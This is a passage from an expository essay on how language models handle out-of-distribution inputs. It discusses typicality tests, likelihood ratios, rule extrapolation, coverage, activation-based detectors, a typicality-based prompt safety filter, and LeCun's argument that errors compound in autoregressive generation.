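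But the typicality rule would also reject the Apache licence, which is so common in the Pile that a model trained on that corpus can probably predict most of it at close to 0 bits per token. It would be strange to call such a common passage out of distribution. The rule fails here because the theorem assumes a single source whose statistics show up in every long sequence. Web text is a mixture of many sources, including licences near 0 bits per token and password lists near 6, and a band wide enough to include both would also include the transoms.

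### Image models that preferred foreign data

Researchers first noticed the threshold rule failing on images. Nalisnick and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then measured its surprise on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The model's surprise was 2.389 bits per colour value on the house numbers and 3.464 on new photographs of animals and vehicles, the opposite of what they expected. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference was about 3,300 bits per image.

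The same thing happened when a model trained on pictures of clothing was tested on handwritten digits, and it happened with three kinds of generator. One of them, PixelCNN, predicts an image one step at a time, much as a language model predicts text. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to the animals and vehicles than to house numbers. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the effect as strongest when the foreign data are "simpler" than the training data, which would make house numbers a milder version of the transoms.

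The KL divergence helps explain why training does not prevent a model from giving a high likelihood to images its source would never produce. The divergence weights each input by its probability under the source, so these images contribute nothing to it directly. A model can be close to its source on average and still give individual images of this kind a high likelihood, as long as together they take up little of the model's total probability.

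In a follow-up, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that the house numbers were outside the model's typical set despite their high likelihood. This would fit the fact that images sampled from the animal-and-vehicle model never looked like house numbers. They turned the idea into a test:

1. Average the model's surprise over the training set, as an estimate of the entropy.
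2. Draw many random batches from held-out data of the same kind, and record how far each batch's average surprise is from that estimate.
3. Set the tolerance so that 99% of these batches fall within it.
4. Reject a new batch if its average surprise is further away than that, in either direction.

For the model trained on pictures of animals and vehicles, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house numbers, every batch of ten, and only about 1% of batches of new animals and vehicles. But when a PixelCNN trained on clothing was given pictures of letters, the test rejected only 1% of batches, even with 25 images in each. The letters had the same average surprise under the model as the clothing. Any test that reduces an input to its average surprise will miss data from another source if their average matches that of the training data.

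A text prompt can act as its own batch because it contains many tokens. This helps with long prompts, but not with a foreign text whose average surprise is normal.

### What a perfect model of the source would still leave open

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density model would not solve the problem. They start from the principle that whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how we represent it. For example, a detector should classify a point the same way whether it is written in Cartesian or polar coordinates.

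For continuous data such as images, a probability density violates this principle. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when a change of coordinates stretches or squeezes a region. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a reversible change of coordinates can give every point any chosen density. One such change makes the density the same everywhere, so neither a threshold nor a typicality test can reject anything. They also prove that a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution.

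The proof doesn't carry over directly to text, because a sequence of tokens has an actual probability that relabelling the sequences does not change. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that a similar choice remains, because someone has to decide which texts count as the same. If a question can be worded in 1,000 equally likely ways, each wording has about 10 bits more surprise than the question itself. A greeting with only one wording doesn't have its probability divided this way. So a rare greeting can be more probable than any wording of a common question, even though the question is more probable when all its wordings are counted together.

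The same is true of the coin. If we record only the number of heads, the most likely outcome is 90, and 100 is one of the less likely ones. This removes the paradox of the most likely sequence, but only because we chose to ignore the order of the tosses. For text, the source's probabilities don't determine which differences to ignore.

### Comparing with a second model

Le Lan and Dinh are more hopeful about *likelihood ratios*, which compare the probability of an input under the source with its probability under a background distribution:

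$$\log_2 \frac{p_{\text{source}}(x)}{p_{\text{background}}(x)}.$$

A change of coordinates affects both densities equally, so the ratio stays the same. The ratio also removes much of the effect of entropy. A background model would predict the 1,690th "transom" as easily as the main model does, so the repetitions would add almost nothing to the score. A plain threshold is the special case in which the background treats every input as equally likely, which poorly describes the strange inputs people encounter.

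According to Nalisnick and colleagues, Jie Ren and colleagues (2019) trained the background model on perturbed copies of the original data. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) instead used a general pretrained model as the background and the same model, fine-tuned on a narrow subject, as the source. If fine-tuning on medical questions makes a new question more probable, that question is probably medical too. The method needs no extra training, and they found it surprisingly effective. They also used the ratio of the two models' probabilities to decide which model should answer a question.

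This works because the fine-tuned model has a narrow source and the pretrained model provides a broader one to compare it with. The pretrained model itself has no obvious broader source for comparison, so the original question about general-purpose models remains open. A likelihood ratio measures only how much better one source explains a prompt than another, so a prompt that neither source would produce can still get a high ratio.

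### A change of style and a change of meaning

Knowing that a text comes from another source is not enough to know whether the difference matters. Arora and colleagues distinguish two kinds of difference. A *background shift* changes features that are irrelevant to the task. For example, when a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative moves from films to books, the word "movie" is replaced by "book", but "beautifully" is still praise. A *semantic shift* introduces a new class, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to a system for booking flights.

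They compared two detectors. One was GPT-2, fine-tuned on the familiar texts, which scored each input by its perplexity. The other was a classifier trained on the same texts, which counted an input as foreign if it gave no label a high probability. In the scores below, 0.5 is again no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Familiar texts | Foreign texts | Kind of shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
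|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Longer film reviews (IMDB) | background | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| News in five categories | News in 36 other categories | semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Wikipedia text in four classes | Wikipedia text in ten other classes | semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |

Perplexity was excellent at detecting changes of style but mediocre at detecting changes of meaning. This makes sense because a text's probability depends on all of its words, and most of them have little to do with the task. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) proposed a test on a text classifier's internal activations, which also detected changes of style (background shift) better than changes of meaning.

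Perplexity also predicted errors poorly, so inputs that are rare under this view may be harmless. The classifier trained on short film reviews correctly labelled 93.8% of new film reviews and 94.4% of the business reviews, although perplexity separated the two kinds of review almost perfectly. In another pair of datasets, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%, even though perplexity separated the two sets slightly less well, at 0.946.

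### Typicality as a safety filter

One recent use of typicality is to filter dangerous prompts. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should model what safe requests look like instead of trying to list every kind of harmful request. Their system, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones, and rejects any prompt that differs too much from the safe ones.

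T3 compares a prompt with a collection of safe prompts instead of using the probability of its text. Three existing models each convert the prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each embedding, T3 computes four measures of the prompt's position relative to its nearest neighbours in the collection, such as whether it is close enough to any safe example. T3 learns which combinations of the resulting 12 numbers are normal for safe prompts. In Le Lan and Dinh's terms, the embedding is an explicit choice of which differences between texts to ignore. The source is now the collection of safe prompts rather than everything the language model was trained on.

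On OffensEval, a benchmark of offensive language, the better version of T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe texts when set to catch 95% of the offensive ones. The best rival, Google's Perspective API, flagged 52%. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, T3 flagged 16% of safe prompts, compared with 67% for the best safety classifier. A single version trained on English worked almost as well in more than a dozen other languages as in English.

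These figures may overstate how well T3 detects harmful text, because in most of the tests the harmful texts came from the benchmark and the safe ones from the collection T3 had learned from. One benchmark, HatEval, consists of Twitter posts, while the safe collection consists of instructions to chatbots. A detector could separate the two by style without recognising hatred. T3 did much worse on XSTest, where harmful requests are worded like harmless ones. Its two versions scored 0.58 and 0.68, while DuoGuard, a dedicated safety classifier, scored 0.84.

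Ganguly and colleagues also tried a case in which style could hardly help. They took pairs of chatbot responses in which people had preferred one and rejected the other, and treated the preferred responses as the safe collection. The two responses in a pair often differed by only a few words, and many of the preferred ones contained profanity. T3 and every other method they tried scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. But T3 scored 0.98 against an attack that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions, so it can detect some harmful prompts written to look innocent. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the method works only if the safe collection represents safe use and harmful text lies elsewhere in the embedding space.

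## Third view: an input is out of distribution if it breaks the patterns the model has learned

In the miniature language, "a cat sat" leaves the prefix tree after one word, but it has the same order of article, noun and verb as all four training sentences. Under this view, that shared structure puts it in distribution, while "sat the a" is out of distribution because it breaks the order.

This view explains the fnurzle better than comparing strings or probabilities does. The question about it was new and improbable, but it was about someone dropping a glass object in a living room, and training text contains many descriptions of broken glass.

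The hard part is saying which patterns a model has learned without first looking at where it succeeds.

### One training sentence and its neighbours

*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) presents an early neural language model built around this idea. The standard models of the time counted short runs of words, usually three at a time, and in effect joined those runs together to handle a new sentence. They treated words as unrelated symbols, so "cat" was no more similar to "dog" than to "ran".

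Bengio and colleagues wanted a model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" to give "A dog was running in a room" almost as high a probability. Their network represents each word as a list of 30 to 100 numbers, which it learns during training, and computes the next word's probabilities from the lists for the preceding words. Words with similar roles should end up with similar lists. Because the computation is smooth, a small change in the numbers makes only a small change in the probabilities.

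So training on one sentence also raises the probability of its neighbours. Six of the seven words in the cat sentence (all but "in") have a close substitute in the dog sentence. Choosing either word at each of those positions gives 2^6 = 64 sentences, and ten options at each position would give a million. The number of neighbours grows exponentially with the number of replaceable words, which is how a finite training set can inform predictions about so many unseen sentences.

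The same thing happens to "a cat sat" if a model treats "the" and "a" as identical when they appear in a prefix. One of the four training sentences begins with "a". Two of the four have "cat" after the article, and one of those two ends in "sat". The model therefore gives "a cat sat" a probability of 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16, where the counting program gave it zero. "Sat the a" still has a probability of zero, because no training sentence begins with a verb.

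Four sentences are weak evidence that the two articles are alike, because they show only that both can come before "dog". If the writer never puts "a" before "cat", the model has generalised wrongly. In a real corpus, two common words share far more contexts.

On the Brown corpus, a collection of about 1.2 million words of English, the best counting model had a perplexity of 312 on test text. The best neural network, averaged with a three-word counting model, had a perplexity of 252, or about 0.3 fewer bits per word. The gap was smaller on a larger set of news articles, at 117 to 109. On the Brown corpus, using four preceding words instead of two improved the network but not the counting models.

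### Breaking one rule and keeping another

Similar words are a mild kind of novelty. A harder test is a prompt that definitely breaks one pattern but leaves another intact. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call success on this test *rule extrapolation*. It works as follows:

1. Choose a formal language, which is a set of strings with exact rules. One such language contains every string with a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, such as "ab" and "aaabbb". It has two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and every a comes before every b.
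2. Train a model from scratch on strings that obey both rules.
3. Give it a prompt such as "bbaab", which breaks the order rule beyond repair.
4. Let the model finish the string, and check whether the numbers are equal. Adding a single "a" gives "bbaaba", which has three of each.

No training string begins with "b", so the training loss doesn't depend on how the model completes prompts that do. Reizinger and colleagues nevertheless found that a trained Transformer completed 43.7% of such prompts with equal numbers of a's and b's, up from zero before training.

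They then trained two more versions, adding a training signal meant to encourage the behaviour in one and discourage it in the other. All three models reached the same test loss, but they obeyed the counting rule at very different rates. Reizinger and colleagues therefore attribute the 43.7% to *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its training procedure to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

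Mészáros and colleagues extended the test to six languages and five kinds of network. The table shows how often three of these networks followed the unbroken rule. An LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time and updates a memory as it goes. Mamba is a newer design that also updates a memory as it reads. "Chance" is the score of a program that picks every token at random.

| Rule the prompt breaks | Rule it can still keep | Chance | Transformer | LSTM | Mamba |
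|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b | Even number of a's | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| b's before a's | Even number of a's | 0.50 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| a's before b's | Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Round brackets paired and nested | Square brackets paired and nested | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| a's before b's before c's | Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.003 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
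| Round brackets paired | Square brackets paired | 0.13 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

No design does best on every language. The Transformer did badly on the two languages that require telling odd numbers from even ones, but it also scored below chance on ordinary prompts from those languages, so it had not learned the rule. This failure did not show in its test loss, which on the first language was 0.277, almost the same as the LSTM's 0.276.

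The figures are somewhat high because Mészáros and colleagues took the highest accuracy from each training run and averaged these over five runs. Results also varied a lot between runs. In a small pilot, people who had seen three example strings beat chance on two of the languages but did worse than the best network on each.

To explain why a model should keep following one rule when an input breaks the other, Mészáros and colleagues propose that an ideal learner would prefer simple explanations. It would consider every computer program that could have produced the training strings and give a program K bits long a weight of 2^(−K), so a program 10 bits longer than another would count about a thousandth as much. Many programs that fit the training strings equally well give different predictions for "bbaab". More training data can't settle which prediction is right, so the learner's prediction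 depends on the weights.

No computer can carry out this calculation, but a Transformer's training somewhat resembled it. Mészáros and colleagues tracked the probability the Transformer assigned to every eight-letter string of a's and b's. The probability first concentrated on strings with the letters in the right order, and only later on those that also had equal numbers of each. They argue that the order rule is simpler, so a preference for simplicity would favour learning it first.

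### When two fragments are interchangeable

Rule extrapolation shows that models can use a pattern outside the training support, but it doesn't predict which new inputs a particular training set prepares a model for. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, offer a way to calculate this. (Their framework is also known as "The Coverage Principle", a name it shares with a separate paper on pretraining.)

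Suppose that a model answers questions made of three tokens, and that its training set contains these:

- Ann, mother, birthplace → Paris
- Bob, sister, birthplace → Paris
- Ann, mother, employer → Renault

"Ann, mother" and "Bob, sister" have appeared in the same context, "birthplace", with the same answer. If the two fragments are interchangeable, the answer to "Bob, sister, employer" must be Renault, although that question is not in the training set. That answer is correct if Ann's mother is Bob's sister. But two different women may both have been born in Paris, so one shared context is weak evidence that the fragments are interchangeable.

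The definition therefore includes a strength of evidence, r. Two fragments are interchangeable at strength r if the training set contains both of them in at least r identical contexts and the answers agree every time. An input is *covered* at strength r if a series of such swaps can turn it into a training input. A learner that relies only on swapping fragments has no basis for answering an uncovered input.

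To test this, Chang and colleagues built artificial tasks in which the result of each step comes from a random table. In the simplest task, the first two tokens determine a hidden intermediate result, just as "Ann, mother" determines a person. That result and the third token then determine the answer. Because the tables are random, a model can exploit almost nothing except interchangeable fragments.

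They trained a network with the GPT-2 design on 10,000 examples with a set of 50 tokens. On inputs that required a table entry missing from the training data, its accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, no better than guessing, however long they trained it. On new combinations of familiar entries, accuracy depended on r. The model soon learned inputs with many shared contexts but improved slowly on those with few, even over 50,000 passes through the data. By the usual standard, all of these combinations are in distribution, but they differ in their degree of coverage.

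The framework also predicts how much data a model needs. For a set of v tokens, the number of training examples needed to cover every new combination of familiar entries grows roughly as

$$n \approx v^{c}, \qquad c = 2.5 - \frac{0.5}{r}.$$

The exponent c is 2 if one shared context is enough, 2.25 if the model needs two, and close to 2.5 if it needs many. Chang and colleagues proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, this much data is enough and that some tasks need this much when r is 2 or more. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data needed by about 4.8. For a task with one more step, the exponent was 2.58, which multiplies it by about 6. The exponents barely changed between models of 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so the data rather than the size of the model determined the boundary in these tasks. A Mamba model's exponent also fell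 within the predicted range.

The models failed to master tasks in which the second token also affects the last step directly, even when the training set contained 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations. In such a task, the answer depends on the word "mother" as well as on who the mother is, so "Ann, mother" and "Bob, sister" are not interchangeable even though they lead to the same person. One model reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but its internal vectors still represented the same intermediate result differently depending on the second token.

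Training a model to write out the intermediate result before answering made learning more efficient. On the longer task, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76. The training helped less on the task the models had failed, where accuracy improved but was still not perfect.

With real language, unlike random tables, a model might still handle an uncovered input, which is one that swapping fragments can't explain. A model that has learned that addition works in either order can get 7 + 5 from 5 + 7, and a model can reuse a skill learned in one step of a problem in another step. Chang and colleagues list both as separate ways to generalise beyond coverage. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) distinguishes coverage, which concerns new data within a fixed task, from generalising to a new task made by combining familiar operations.

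### An improbable prompt that shows a familiar task

Many prompts don't look like ordinary documents. One lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" on separate lines, followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gives the highest probability to "Polish". This is *in-context learning*, where a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters.

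Under the second view, this prompt is unusual. A biography typically goes from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, and rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain why the model can still answer. They suppose that each training document has a hidden *concept*, such as "short biography", which governs how its tokens follow one another. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Its prediction for a prompt is then an average over concepts:

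$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concepts}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt}) \, p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Each example in the prompt is evidence about the concept. The unnatural joins between examples may mislead the model, but only by a limited amount each time. Suppose each example gives 4 bits of evidence for the right concept over a rival, and each join removes at most 1 bit. Ten examples then leave at least 30 bits, or odds of about a billion to one. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions become as good as possible as the number of examples grows, if each example gives more evidence against every rival concept than a join removes. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence while the loss at each join stays the same.

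What matters in this account is whether the concept is familiar, even if the prompt as a whole is improbable. Xie and colleagues tested it on artificial documents generated from five concepts, about 10 million tokens in total. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples in the prompt, a 16-layer Transformer predicted the right token 85% of the time and an LSTM 96%. They then changed one thing at a time:

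- With only one concept in the training documents, extra examples in the prompt no longer helped.
- With random training documents that contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, in-context learning failed. Having seen all the pairs was not enough.
- With prompts from five concepts that were not in the training documents, it failed again.

The last test is the best evidence for the third view, because the prompts had the same artificial format as before and only the concept was new. But there were only five training concepts, and the result might differ for a model trained on a much wider variety of tasks.

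The theory assumes that the model matches the source exactly. Reizinger and colleagues prove that coming close is not enough. However small the allowed KL divergence between the two, some model within that limit gives the wrong answer to some sufficiently long prompts of this kind. Such prompts are so improbable that getting them wrong hardly affects the loss.

### Looking for the boundary inside the model

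In artificial tasks, researchers know the patterns because they wrote them. For a model trained on ordinary text, they can instead look at its *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes while processing an input. If inputs that fit a learned pattern produce activations in the same region, activations outside that region might show that an input breaks the pattern.

The simplest definition of such a region is the *convex hull* of the training points. For points on a flat sheet, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new point inside the hull counts as interpolation, and one outside counts as extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that almost every new input is outside the hull. They cite a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point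 almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100, that is roughly 11 trillion points.

Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and recorded 512 numbers from inside it for each image. When they used only 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test images were inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers, the share fell to 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Such networks still classify new images well, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor predictor of performance. Language models use vectors with thousands of numbers, so by the same reasoning nearly every new prompt would be outside the hull, and the hull would be as unhelpful as exact string matching is for long texts.

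Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but disputes the choice of space. A car driving between two towns on a curved coastal road is always between them as measured along the road, but it is almost never on the straight line that joins them on a map. Activations may likewise follow a few curved dimensions within a much larger space. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of small image classifiers to 8, or even 4, and found that the classifiers kept their accuracy. In the compressed space, most test images were inside the hull.

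So whether an image is inside the hull depends on how you describe the image, much as Le Lan and Dinh found for probability densities. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that being close to training points predicted correct answers better than being inside the hull. A point can be inside the hull but far from every training example, or just outside it and close to one. Both studies used images, so they show possible problems with using a hull for text, but not how a language model behaves.

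Other researchers follow an input through the layers of a language model. In *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on 360 arithmetic word problems from the MultiArith dataset. They then tested it on other MultiArith problems and on ten other datasets. For each answer, they averaged the activations over its tokens at every layer and measured how much the average changed from one layer to the next. Up to about the 20th layer, the changes were small for all the datasets. After that they grew, then soon shrank again for the MultiArith problems but stayed large for the other datasets.

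Their detector turns this into a score by recording the typical position of the familiar problems at each layer, measuring how far a new problem is from that position, and averaging how much this distance changes between neighbouring layers. On the usual scale, where 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.988 on more distant subjects such as geometry, compared with 0.856 for the best rival method, and 0.926 on other sets of word problems, compared with 0.603. But its correlation with whether the answers were correct was only about 0.16, so it was far better at identifying where a problem came from than at predicting whether the model would solve it.

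The typo experiment in *At the Edge of Understanding* has a clearer boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, because the training stories contained essentially no misspellings. Its model was a small version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters. The paper analyzes the model's activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to represent each activation vector as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Each vector had 512 numbers, and the dictionary had 4,096 features. The autoencoder should reconstruct familiar kinds of activations accurately with few features.

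As the experimenters added typos to 50 stories, the number of active features in the sixth layer rose almost linearly. With a typo in every word, it was nearly 30% higher than for the clean text. They also computed an "energy score", which adds the reconstruction error to the strength of each active feature, giving more weight to features that rarely occur in training. It averaged 527.9 for clean text and 568.7 when half the words had a typo. When only a fifth of the words had typos, the scores overlapped heavily with those of clean text, so the method separates clean text from text with typos better on average than in individual cases.

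A higher feature count doesn't by itself prove that an input is unfamiliar, since random errors also make a text more complicated. A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence. The experimenters sorted misspelled stories by energy score and fine-tuned the model on equal-sized groups. Final loss on misspelled text was more than 3% lower after training on stories above the 70th percentile than after training on the bottom tenth, apparently because the high-scoring stories contained more that the model had yet to learn. The score was also nearly uncorrelated with two standard measures of unfamiliarity (absolute correlations below 0.09).

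Features can also reveal a change of subject. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* describes a detector for Google's Gemma 2 that learns which features usually follow others from one layer to the next. In an early version of the method, checking for familiar pairs of features in neighbouring layers scored 0.916, versus 0.845 for checking single features. The detector did much worse on 150 narrowly defined customer requests, because many of them activated the same features. It can recognise a new pattern only if the dictionary of features is detailed enough to represent it.

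### Whether the view is circular

If the only evidence that a model has learned a pattern is that it gives good answers, the third view can't explain why models fail. An input would count as out of distribution exactly when the model failed on it, so "models fail on out-of-distribution inputs" would be true by definition.

Wang and colleagues come close to this. They could not inspect Llama 2's training data, so they adopted a criterion from earlier work and checked that their ten unfamiliar sets exceeded the base model's abilities. With that criterion, we would learn nothing new from finding that the model does badly on out-of-distribution problems. The objection applies less to their detector, because it can distinguish the fine-tuning set from the others without knowing which answers are correct.

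The artificial tasks avoid circular reasoning by fixing the patterns in advance. Chang and colleagues' program computes coverage from the training set alone, before anyone has tested a model. It would have counted against the theory if the model had succeeded on uncovered inputs, or if its results had not depended on the number of shared contexts. Xie and colleagues likewise fixed the list of training concepts before prompting their model.

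But the model may not have learned every pattern in its training data. The Transformer that Mészáros and colleagues trained on a's and b's obeyed the counting rule on every ordinary prompt and on 66% of the prompts that broke the order rule. It may have learned to make the numbers of a's and b's equal but sometimes made mistakes. Or it may have learned something narrower, such as writing one "b" for each "a" in the opening run. We can't tell which from its answers to ordinary prompts, because both rules give the same result on every training string. If we use its answers to the unusual prompts to decide, we can't then use the same answers to test the third view.

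We can get around this by working out the pattern from some unusual prompts and predicting the model's answers to others, or by looking for the pattern in the activations. Chang and colleagues found that fragments with the same intermediate result produced similar activations. The similarity was stronger when more shared contexts supported it, and absent for uncovered inputs. Changing these activations changed the model's answers, which is evidence that the model uses the pattern.

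Even when the patterns are known, an input can follow some and break others, so it may not be simply in or out of distribution. "Bbaab" breaks one rule and can still satisfy the other. The 1,700 transoms follow the very simple rule of repeating the last word but break the rule that a question should ask something. Someone who calls such an input out of distribution has to say which pattern it breaks.

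Nobody has such a list of learned patterns for ordinary language. Chang and colleagues' program requires inputs that have a fixed length and a single correct answer, and web text has neither. For a general-purpose chatbot, we can therefore use the third view to suggest why a particular answer went wrong, but we can rarely use it to predict the error.

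## Fourth view: a model leaves its distribution by writing its own text

When a chatbot writes a long answer, most of the tokens it reads are its own. In pretraining, a model predicts each token from a prefix of real text. In a rollout, it samples a token, adds it to the prefix and predicts the next token from the longer prefix, so a mistake becomes part of its input. Under the fourth view, a model can therefore start from an ordinary prompt and end up out of distribution because of the text it has written.

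Suppose a model of the miniature language has learned the order "article, noun, verb" but still gives a probability of 0.001 to opening with "sat". It will write "sat" first in about one sentence in a thousand. No training sentence begins that way, so the training loss never depended on what the model predicts after it, and the second word could be anything. Something similar can happen when a model comments on a chess game and writes that a player has captured the queen, although the queen is still on the board. Chess books rarely contain that mistake, and the model now has to continue from a description that contradicts itself.

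Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias* because training exposes the model only to real prefixes. *SOAR* (2026), a paper on a similar problem in image generators, traces the idea to work on language models by Samy Bengio and colleagues in 2015. Their partial remedy, *scheduled sampling*, occasionally replaces a real token in the training prefix with one the model predicted.

### LeCun's argument that errors compound

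The computer scientist Yann LeCun gave the best-known version of the worry at a New York University debate in March 2023, on a slide that called autoregressive language models "doomed". *Autoregressive* means that the model generates each token from the ones before it. The Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces a thread in which LeCun pictures the correct answers as a tree and lets e be the probability that any generated token leaves it. An answer of H tokens is then correct with probability

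$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^H.$$

According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, the slide states the assumption that errors are independent. Even a small e has a large effect over a long answer:

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

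LeCun concluded that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem, which would take models that are fluent without being autoregressive.

The same formula supports a more optimistic reading. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate how many steps a task can have before the chance of success falls to one half. The answer is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e), or roughly 0.69/e. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step gains less than one percentage point on a short test, but the length of task it can complete half the time grows from 69 steps to 693.

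The formula multiplies the probability that each token is correct given that all earlier tokens are correct, so strictly speaking it doesn't involve exposure bias. The result would be the same even if a model's mistakes had no effect on its later predictions. The fourth view matters for what happens after the first error, when the formula already counts the answer as wrong.

### Replies to the argument

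Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems satisfy its two assumptions, that errors are independent and that no error can be undone. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether training might make the process correct itself.

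The formula also gives every token the same chance of ruining the answer, which looks wrong. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) examined answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, one token at a time. At each position, they tried the other likely tokens, had the model finish the answer many times, and recorded the final answers. On one trivia question, most completions named the right actor, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, after which nearly all named Mia Sara. Similar shifts occurred at tokens as minor as a punctuation mark.

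Uneven errors don't by themselves make long answers more reliable. If ten decisive tokens each go wrong 10% of the time, the chance of a correct answer is 0.9^10, or 35%, about the same as for 1,000 tokens with an error rate of 0.001. Uneven errors help only if the number of decisive tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer. That seems likely for much ordinary prose, and less likely for a long calculation in which every digit must be right.

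Whether a model can undo its errors matters more. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model that can be on track or off track and can get back on track after an error. Suppose that a model goes off track with probability 0.001 per token and, once off track, recovers with probability 0.01 per token. The chance of being on track then settles at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%, whether the answer has 10,000 tokens or a million.

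Recovery also changes what e means. If an answer may include the words "that's wrong, let me redo it", a wrong digit halfway through doesn't take the answer out of the tree of correct answers, because it can still end correctly. The e in the formula would then be much smaller than the rate of visible mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, add that a separate program could check the text as the model writes it, back up after an error and try another token.

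It's also doubtful that generating one token at a time is the cause. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the chain rule is exact, so a perfect next-token predictor would make no errors to compound. Diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and fill in the tokens over several steps, also have the same mismatch. *MemDLM* (2026) compares such a model's loss when the visible tokens come from a real answer with its loss when they come from the model's own earlier steps. For a standard model, the ratio between the two losses rose steeply as generation went on.

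### Whether improbable text is worse text

The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* started a discussion of a more mathematical argument. Let q be the model and p the true source. When the model writes a long text, the source's average surprise at it is

$$h_q + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \quad \text{bits per token},$$

where h_q is the entropy rate of the model's own text and the KL divergence is also per token. Real text has an average surprise of h. If the difference between the two is τ, then a typical text by the model is about 2^(−τH) times as probable under the source as a typical real text of the same length. With τ = 0.1 and H = 1,000, that is a factor of 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30). The argument concludes that a model has to generalise further and further out of distribution as it writes.

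The ratio changes exponentially, much as the KL divergence between whole sequences grows with their length, but it is a poor measure of quality. Suppose a model uses British spellings where the source prefers American ones, and each British spelling lowers the text's log-probability by 5 bits. Twenty of them make an essay 2^100 times less probable but no worse to read. A wrong digit in the final line of a calculation might lower the log-probability by only 3 bits and make the whole answer useless.

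The ratio can also move the other way. The argument assumes that model text has higher entropy than real text, but only the model's loss on real text has to be at least h. For example, the coin that lands heads 90% of the time typically produces 10 tails in 100 tosses. A bad imitation that lands heads 80% of the time typically produces 20 tails, and such a sequence is about 3.5 billion times less probable under the true source than a typical real one. Another bad imitation, which always lands heads, has no variety, yet its sequence is about 3.5 billion times *more* probable under the true source than a typical real one.

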